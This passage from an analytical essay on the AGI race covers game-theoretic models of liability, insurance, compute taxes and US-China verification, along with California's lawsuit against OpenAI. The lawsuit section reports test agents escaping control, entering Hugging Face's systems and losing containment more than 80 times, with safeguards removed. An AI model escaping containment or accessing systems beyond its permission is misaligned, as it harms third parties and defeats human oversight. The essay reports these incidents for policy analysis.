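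*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model and corrects another of its formulas. The formula gives the condition for a "suicide region", Tan's term for the range of prizes for which companies race at an expected loss. In the example, Tan's condition implies that this region exists only if the damage D is above 107, but Kapelko's condition, which follows from the model's own thresholds, puts the minimum at about 11.

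### Whether someone will deploy anyway

Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges this, explaining that the RAND model reaches a different conclusion because its players can still choose restraint, while in Tan's model the rival's acceleration is the default. If both players can choose to wait, D no longer cancels. The next table assumes that D is 200, that nobody gains or loses anything while both wait, and that each has an even chance of leading if both try to deploy.

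| D = 200 | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −46 |
| **Deploy** | −14 | −30 |

This is a stag hunt. A player should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 53 per cent likely to wait. If D rises to 400, the threshold falls to 18 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal to players who might trust each other, but it doesn't affect the choice of a player who is certain that its rival will go ahead.

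Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back normally survives. Because restraint avoids the damage, the prospect of that damage deters a first strike. AI developers are in a similar position whenever their own restraint lowers the chance of a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so the fear of a shared disaster makes it more cautious.

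### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan doubts some researchers' expectation that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, will make developers more cautious. An accident may persuade everyone that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out, so a larger D would not change their decisions.

Greater fear of disaster may even speed up the race. Suppose each player believes its own system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent. With D at 200, the leader's advantage is 54 instead of 32, because letting the rival go first makes the disaster more likely. If an accident raises the players' estimate of D to 400, the advantage grows to 74. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. Among developers who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who worry most about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

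Developers can also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they believed. In the original example, a fall in π from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts the leader's advantage from 32 to 20 without any law. The company responsible for an accident also usually loses money that its rivals do not. If the leader expects a disaster to cost it 40 in lost customers and lawsuits, and the chance of a disaster is the original 30 per cent, its advantage falls by 12.

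The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI's pauses and its November agreements with outside evaluators are what one would expect if private losses slow a company. ITPro describes the agreements as a response to pressure over such incidents. Google had no comparable accident to explain and kept up its releases, as one would expect if shared danger doesn't slow a company. Anthropic's November delay doesn't fit the theory, because it followed no new accident. Tan accepts that a warning shot can work if it leads governments to impose liability or share the prize.

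### When the company cannot pay, or nobody can make it

A company with assets of 50 cannot pay 107. In the example, it would expect to lose 0.3 × 50 = 15, which leaves the leader an advantage of 17, and raising the liability would not reduce that advantage. Small companies are the hardest to deter, and they can still take large risks. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and regards liability as most useful for disasters that society survives.

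Courts also have to trace the harm to the company. If they could do so only half the time, the liability would have to double to about 213. Tracing may be difficult when criminals use a model whose weights anyone can download, or when agents from several companies acted on the same systems. The attack on Hugging Face was relatively easy to trace because the victim noticed it and told OpenAI.

After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court left to enforce liability. Tan therefore proposes collecting the money in advance. Before deploying, a developer would place a deposit with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, and would lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan's equation multiplies the deposit by the chance of a disaster, which would suit a payment made after a disaster. If the developer is certain to lose the deposit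 for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 32 is enough in the example.

The smaller sum is attractive, but the scheme works only if someone can tell a safe system from a dangerous one before certifying it for release, and can notice if a company uses an uncertified system internally. Tan argues that developers cannot know beforehand which failures would be survivable, so a penalty for uncertified deployment reduces fatal failures too. This is plausible if both kinds of failure have the same cause and the tests can detect it. A developer that expects total dominance may also accept losing the deposit in order to win, which is why Tan would combine liability with sharing the prize.

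### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, for smaller accidents that could have become disasters. Courts cannot collect for the largest disasters, so he wants them to charge more for these accidents.

Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the same way but causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm from the larger accident is $10 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion if it happened. A court could instead add $10 million/0.01 = $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. The developer's expected payment would then be $10.5 million, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

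The court would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil would remove in these cases. The method covers only dangers that tend to produce smaller accidents first. A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents and neglecting the risk of a large one, such as by keeping its agents away from anyone likely to sue. And a company still can't pay $1 billion in damages if it doesn't have the money.

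### What insurance would add

Compulsory insurance addresses the last problem. If the developer in Tan's model had to insure for 107, an insurer would have to charge at least 0.3 × 107 = 32, which equals the leader's advantage. Without insurance, a company with assets of 50 expects to lose only 15. The insurer also collects its premium before deployment, when the company can still change its mind. A developer that raised its chance of a safe system from 70 to 90 per cent would save about 21 on the premium, which gives it a reason to do the safety work.

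All this requires an insurer that can tell 70 per cent from 90 per cent. If it charges every developer the same premium, being careful saves a developer no money on insurance, and buying cover gives a company less to fear from an accident. Insurers normally price a risk from many past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

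Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has allowed them to exclude harm involving generative AI from general liability cover. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for narrower losses, such as those a business suffers when its AI tool performs badly. Such policies may encourage deployers to choose reliable products, but they cover losses far smaller than those from a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of a catastrophic incident that could not be insured, IBTimes Australia reported.

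A law that requires AI developers to carry liability insurance amounts to a ban if no insurer will sell it. A government could avoid this by covering losses above some level itself. It would then have to charge developers for that cover, since free cover would subsidize risk-taking.

### Raising the price of computing power

A tax on the computing power that developers use can be collected without an accident, a victim or a court case. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this idea using a model in which competitors divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Safety work slows developers down, and researchers call this burden the alignment tax or safety tax, although it is not an actual tax.

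Jensen and colleagues find that when competitors are alike, raising the price of computing power, as a tax would, makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A higher price leads developers to buy less of both. Suppose a tax leads each developer to halve its use of computing power. If performance falls by half and safety by 30 per cent, the models become weaker relative to their safeguards. If these figures are reversed, the tax has made matters worse. Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI. A government could make a tax more likely to improve safety by exempting safety research, if it could stop developers from relabelling other work as safety research.

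They also examine subsidies. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because that developer no longer has to choose between safety and keeping up. Supporting a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others often reduces safety, because a small subsidy can bring it level with its rivals, which makes the race closer and more dangerous.

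In Tan's payoffs, if both players have already paid the tax by the time either can deploy, it cancels out of their comparison just as the disaster does, and the leader's advantage is still 32. A tax on computing power can delay the last stage of the race, but a charge meant to prevent premature deployment has to fall on deployment. Developers can also relocate, so the governments that host most of the world's data centres would have to tax computing power together.

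### A tax that companies would choose to pay

No authority can tax rival states, and Kapelko's paper proposes a voluntary alternative to a tax. A regulator would match developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on safety research. Developers would pay because the regulator could arrange and police deals more cheaply than they could themselves.

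Cooperation of this kind speeds up both developers and leaves less time for safety work. The fee therefore has to equal the damage that the deal adds on average, which is what economists call a Pigouvian tax. Kapelko's formula is

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here τ is the time left for safety research, and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds, so the chance of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λτ). The deal multiplies the combined value of the two developers' projects by k, and that value normally grows at rate μ per year.

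If τ is five years and λ is 0.24, the chance of a safe system is 70 per cent, as before. Suppose μ is 20 per cent and two developers, with projects worth 100 each, make a deal that raises the total by 10 per cent, or 20. By the formula, the deal brings deployment forward by one year. If D is 200, the fee is about 14. This is less than the pair's gain, so they will accept if arranging the deal themselves would cost more than 14. If D is 400, the fee is about 29, which is more than the gain, so nobody takes part.

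Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin. In this example, that holds only for disasters that cost less than about 277, which is not much more than the two projects are worth together. A prohibitive fee at least stops a harmful deal, but it also leaves the safety fund empty when the danger is greatest.

The other conditions are demanding too. Two developers who meet through the matchmaker could make their next deal without it to save the fee, so the matchmaker must be able to detect this and exclude them from later deals that are worth more. The research it funds must improve safety without making AI more capable. Some work on understanding models does both, and Kapelko proves that above a critical level of such leakage, the fund cannot keep ahead of the race, however many extra deals are made. Below that level, a fund that starts from almost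 nothing grows slowly, and doubling the number of deals shortens the time it needs by only about 29 per cent.

Kapelko also proves that the fund eventually eliminates the region in which companies race at an expected loss. It does this by making AI safe enough that leading becomes worthwhile, rather than by weakening the reason to lead. In the example with D at 200, the chance of a safe system would have to rise from 70 to 98.3 per cent. The proof excludes the winner-takes-all case, in which the region remains as long as there is any risk. Tan thinks the real race is close to that case.

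### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

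The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim comes closest to what Weil wants, because the state is asking a court to act on the risk of much worse accidents as well as the damage so far.

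| What California asks for | What it would do to the incentive |
|---|---|
| Orders to change how OpenAI develops and tests models | Take away the option of cutting the same corners again |
| Surrender of profits gained through the alleged misconduct | Remove the gain, if a court can measure it |
| Return of money or property acquired through unfair competition | Remove part of the gain |
| $2,500 from each defendant for each violation | Add a sanction, probably a small one |

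The suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would come to $400,000. A count based on every customer who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. Making a company give up its profits can still leave it better off for breaking the rules, because a company that gets caught half the time and returns only its gain keeps half of it on average. OpenAI's profit from an experiment on an unreleased model would also be hard to determine. The orders may therefore matter more than the penalties or the return of profits.

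OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

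Other developers have the same problem, which matters for the race even though it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. A court order against OpenAI alone would slow OpenAI but not its rivals. A ruling on the law would affect more companies, because the same statutes apply to every developer that operates in California. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report based on MediaPost, mentions a separate suit by Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations that asks for a halt to further development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX.

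Obtaining evidence is already a problem. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about. Pusateri says the company has cooperated constructively. Whoever is right, the prospect of lawsuits gives every developer another reason to record fewer incidents.

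California also has a financial stake in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on the industry may settle for less than the deterrence condition requires.

Other states have chosen different claims. In June, Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over harm from ChatGPT, alleging negligence and strict liability among other things, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, which helps when only the developer knows what precautions it took. Suing an executive also puts his own money at stake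 as well as the shareholders'. But Florida's case concerns harm to people who use a product and know who supplied it. California has to persuade a judge that experiments inside a company endanger people who never dealt with it, and no court had ruled on that question by late November.

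## Agreements between the United States and China

No judge can make the American or Chinese government keep a promise about AI, whereas California can ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. An agreement between the two governments therefore lasts only as long as each prefers keeping it to breaking it. As in the RAND model, the threat that the other side will go back to racing can give each government a reason to comply, but only if a breach cannot stay hidden for too long.

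### How fast cheating must come to light

Suppose that each country gets R per period while both keep an agreement. A country that cheats in secret gets T per period for L periods. Its rival then finds out, both race for ever, and the cheat gets P per period. The discount factor δ is today's value of one unit of payoff a period from now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and because the relationship may not last. Keeping the agreement is worth

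R/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth

(T × (1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is 1/2. A discount factor of 0.9 allows a lag of up to 6 periods, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. A discount factor of 0.8 allows a lag of only 3 periods.

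The lag covers the whole time from the breach to the response. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives the condition for a lag of one period and proposes a consortium of developers whose sanctions would start automatically within 72 hours of a verified violation. That would shorten only the last part of the lag, from verification to sanctions. Two governments could still argue for months over whether ambiguous evidence proves a breach.

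Inspectors may also find a cheat by chance instead of after a fixed delay. If they have a probability p of catching it in each period, cooperation holds when

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

With the same payoffs, p must be at least 11 per cent if δ is 0.9 and 25 per cent if δ is 0.8. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80 per cent of the time, so p is 16 per cent if inspectors audit each country in one period out of five, chosen at random. That is enough for the more patient governments, whose δ is 0.9, but not for the others.

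All this assumes that the cheating side falls back to P once its rival responds. If the lead it won in secret is decisive, the response comes too late and the cheating side keeps getting 5 after it is discovered. Because it gets more in every period than the 3 it would get from honesty, cheating is the better choice however patient it is. The next table shows what happens when it is uncertain whether the lead will be decisive.

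| Chance that the lead is decisive | Longest lag if δ = 0.9 | Longest lag if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 25% | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 40% | 1 period | None |
| 50% or more | None | None |

A longer lag also makes a decisive lead more likely, so the real limits are probably tighter. The discount factor falls as AGI approaches, because fewer periods remain in which to punish a defector. An inspection system that is fast enough today could therefore become too slow, even if its speed doesn't change.

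The formula also leaves out what the honest country loses while its rival cheats undetected. In the dilemma, the honest country gets 0 in each of those periods. A government that doubts its ability to detect cheating may therefore refuse to sign even if its rival would have complied.

### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. However, engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

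**Chip counts** are the natural starting point for verifying an agreement, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Each country could declare its stock and let inspectors check serial numbers against the makers' sales records. Random checks work well at declared sites but cannot find undeclared ones. If 1 per cent of the declared entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

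American sales records are already a poor guide to how many AI chips China has. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2026 the head of the chip maker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed smuggling was going on, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in third countries, where counting the chips would not necessarily reveal who was using them.

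Chinese-made chips will make an agreement harder to verify. According to Anews, Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Only China can supply the production records for these chips. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and China would presumably ask for the same access to factories that supply the United States.

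**Power use** can reveal large data centres that a country has not declared. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity of big data centres, based on building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But 5,000 chips need only 7 megawatts and could sit inside an ordinary industrial estate. Inspectors also can't reliably determine from power readings whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

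Inspections inside data centres could check what an operator's chips have been computing. The operator would declare the work, and a monitoring device would record a sample of the data passing between the chips. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. The samples may contain the model itself, which is worth stealing, so inspectors would have to make the comparison without taking anything away. No such inspection system operates between the United States and China.

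Young suggests a cryptographic version. Before a large training run, a developer would publish a coded commitment to its plans that it could not alter later. After the run, it would use a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that it had kept to the plan without revealing anything else. Producing such a proof currently takes far more computation than the work it verifies, so the method is not yet practical for a whole frontier training run.

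**On-chip mechanisms** make the hardware report information about itself, and location is the easiest to report. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such location software, which customers could choose to install. Checking what a chip computes is much harder and remains mostly a research project.

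Each government would also have to trust the other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An American chip that reports its location to an American company is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Monitoring devices that engineers from both countries design and inspect together might be easier to accept.

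Some progress would stay hidden even if all these methods worked. Researchers can find a better training method with a modest number of chips, a spy can carry a finished model out on a disk, and a company can use a model internally without announcing it. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, that a country can usually hide its advances only by not selling them, so it loses income by keeping them secret. But that loss may not matter much to a government that expects the hidden model to build a better one.

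### When information about a rival does harm

A country that inspects whether its rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how capable the rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, this knowledge usually raises the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a similar model to study when it does so.

They find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart can relax, because a little extra haste won't change who wins, but those who learn that they are nearly level take more risks. The second effect is larger only if the race is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

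If small leads matter a lot, inspectors should confirm that a training run stayed below the limit but not disclose how capable the resulting model is. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because the size of a training run is a fair indication of the model's ability.

### Paying a rival with technology

An agreement also has to give the lagging country a reason to stay behind. The leader could pay it to do so, but Stafford and Trager argue that such a deal tends to break down. If the leader pays everything at once, the lagging country can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows until the lagging country can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying.

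Suppose the laggard wants a payment of 5 a year to stay out of the race. If it reentered now, the leader would lose 10 a year, but after five years of falling behind, its reentry would lose the leader only 1 a year. The leader will therefore pay 5 today but not in year six. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start.

Stafford and Trager propose that the country leading in AI share some of its technology with the laggard if the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep the deal. This can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Their model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power if they promise not to build a bomb. About 40 countries could make nuclear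 weapons, but only nine have. Alliances explain part of that restraint, though, and some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology.

Whether the United States and China can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. When everyday AI advances bring large benefits and the stakes of being first are high, the leader agrees to share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. But if the laggard is too close, there may be no deal either. American policy is moving away from such a bargain, since export controls are meant to widen the gap. The controls may weaken China as a competitor and also give the United States less reason to offer it anything.

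Sharing AI would also be risky, because a method that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at hacking. Civilian reactors and bombs, by contrast, use related but different equipment. The leading country would have to find advances that are valuable to its rival but don't help much with the research the agreement forbids.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher punishment in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out how they would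 escalate and to keep large data centres away from cities. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) also discusses deterrence by sabotage.

Sabotage lowers P, the payoff per period to a cheater who has been exposed. If P falls from 1 to −1, the longest detection lag that still deters cheating rises from 6 periods to 10 when δ is 0.9, and from 3 to 4 when δ is 0.8. Sabotage might also deprive the cheater of a lead that would otherwise have become decisive, which a return to racing cannot do. But the saboteur has to act in time, so verification is still necessary, though less urgent.

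To deter a project, sabotage also has to be likely enough to succeed. If a country would gain 100 from a successful project and lose 20 from a wrecked one, it will go ahead unless sabotage has at least an 83 per cent chance of success. If it would lose 50, a 67 per cent chance is enough. Developers can reduce the chance by keeping copies of a model in several places, spreading training over many sites or putting data centres underground.

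The threat of sabotage is also least believable when it would be easiest to carry out. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of value if a rival built superintelligence and 300 in a war, and that sabotage works four times in five. If the country is certain the project will succeed, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 80, which justifies up to a 27 per cent risk of war. If the project has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 16, which justifies a risk of only about 5 per cent. So the country hesitates early on because it may be attacking an ordinary data centre, and by the time it is sure, the model may already exist and have copies elsewhere.

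Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this uncertainty. Intelligence agencies may miss a breakthrough that needs few chips, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance, prompting an attack. Doubt is less dangerous in nuclear deterrence, because a country whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait until it is certain one has happened. A saboteur has to strike first, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous, particularly if the rival cannot tell a limited attack on its computers from the start of a war.

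Supporters can fairly answer that governments will fear sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, and that clear rules are better than improvised ones. Inspections would also help, because a government that can show that a new data centre is serving customers has less reason to fear an attack on it.

### What the two governments had agreed by December

The two governments have so far discussed much more modest measures. According to SCMP (2026), their dialogue began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and President Xi Jinping discussed AI. At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover export controls on chips.

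Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

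The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major operations on its own. The table shows how much progress the two countries had made on each subject.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Who staffs it, and what follows an alert |
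| Next round of the dialogue | Due by November | Due in November | Whether it took place |
| Military use | Humans involved in any major military action | AI must stay under human control | A written text, definitions and a way to check |
| Chips | Tighter limits, including on renting abroad | Opposed to "abuse of export controls" | Any common ground |

The last column has large gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain how the incident channel would operate. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, but by early December press reports had not made clear whether it did.

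The military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on weapons. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should make decisions about nuclear weapons. The new understanding would extend human control to a wider range of operations, if China accepts Bessent's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

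In public, the United States combines limited cooperation with an attempt to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said of AI that "we have to watch it".

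China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue as a supplement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing Xinhua. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Beijing has nevertheless proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

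None of this yet changes either country's reason to race. In a crisis, an incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack. If governments used it honestly, it would also shorten the detection lag for accidents. But it carries only what a government decides to report, so it would do nothing about deliberate cheating.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks might make an agreement easier to enforce, because the same officials handle tariffs and could use them to punish a breach instead of responding with more AI development. But an unrelated trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

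### From narrow bans to a full pause

Amodei describes a range of possible agreements, from narrow bans to a full pause. The examples below also go from modest to ambitious.

| Agreement | What a country gains by secretly breaking it | What its rival has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | It avoids embarrassment | An accident that the country kept quiet |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Faster reactions in battle | How the military's command systems work in practice |
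| Test models before release | A few weeks or months | Missing or false test records |
| Limit training or self-improvement | A lead that may keep growing | Large training runs and the internal use of models |
| Stop frontier development | Possibly a decisive lead | Any hidden project large enough to matter |

The lower agreements on the ladder are easier to enforce only if a party that breaks one stands to lose more than that agreement. A cheat gains less from breaking a narrow ban. If T is only 3.5, with R at 3 and P at 1, the right-hand side of the condition falls to 1/5, and a discount factor of 0.9 allows a lag of 15 periods instead of 6. But P would be that low only if one breach of the narrow ban ended all cooperation. If it ended only the narrow ban, P might be 2.5 and the longest lag would be 6 periods again.

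In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recommends that the two governments next discuss the third row, what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes close to this, but it would not oblige anyone to use them. Each government could enforce such requirements on its own companies, and would then only need to convince the other that it was really enforcing them.

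Limits on training would need most of the inspection methods that are still unfinished, and a full pause would also need those methods to work against small and hidden projects. The two governments could begin testing the methods before agreeing on any limit, for instance by letting joint teams try monitoring devices in data centres that handle nothing secret. Neither government has announced such a trial. Their presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.
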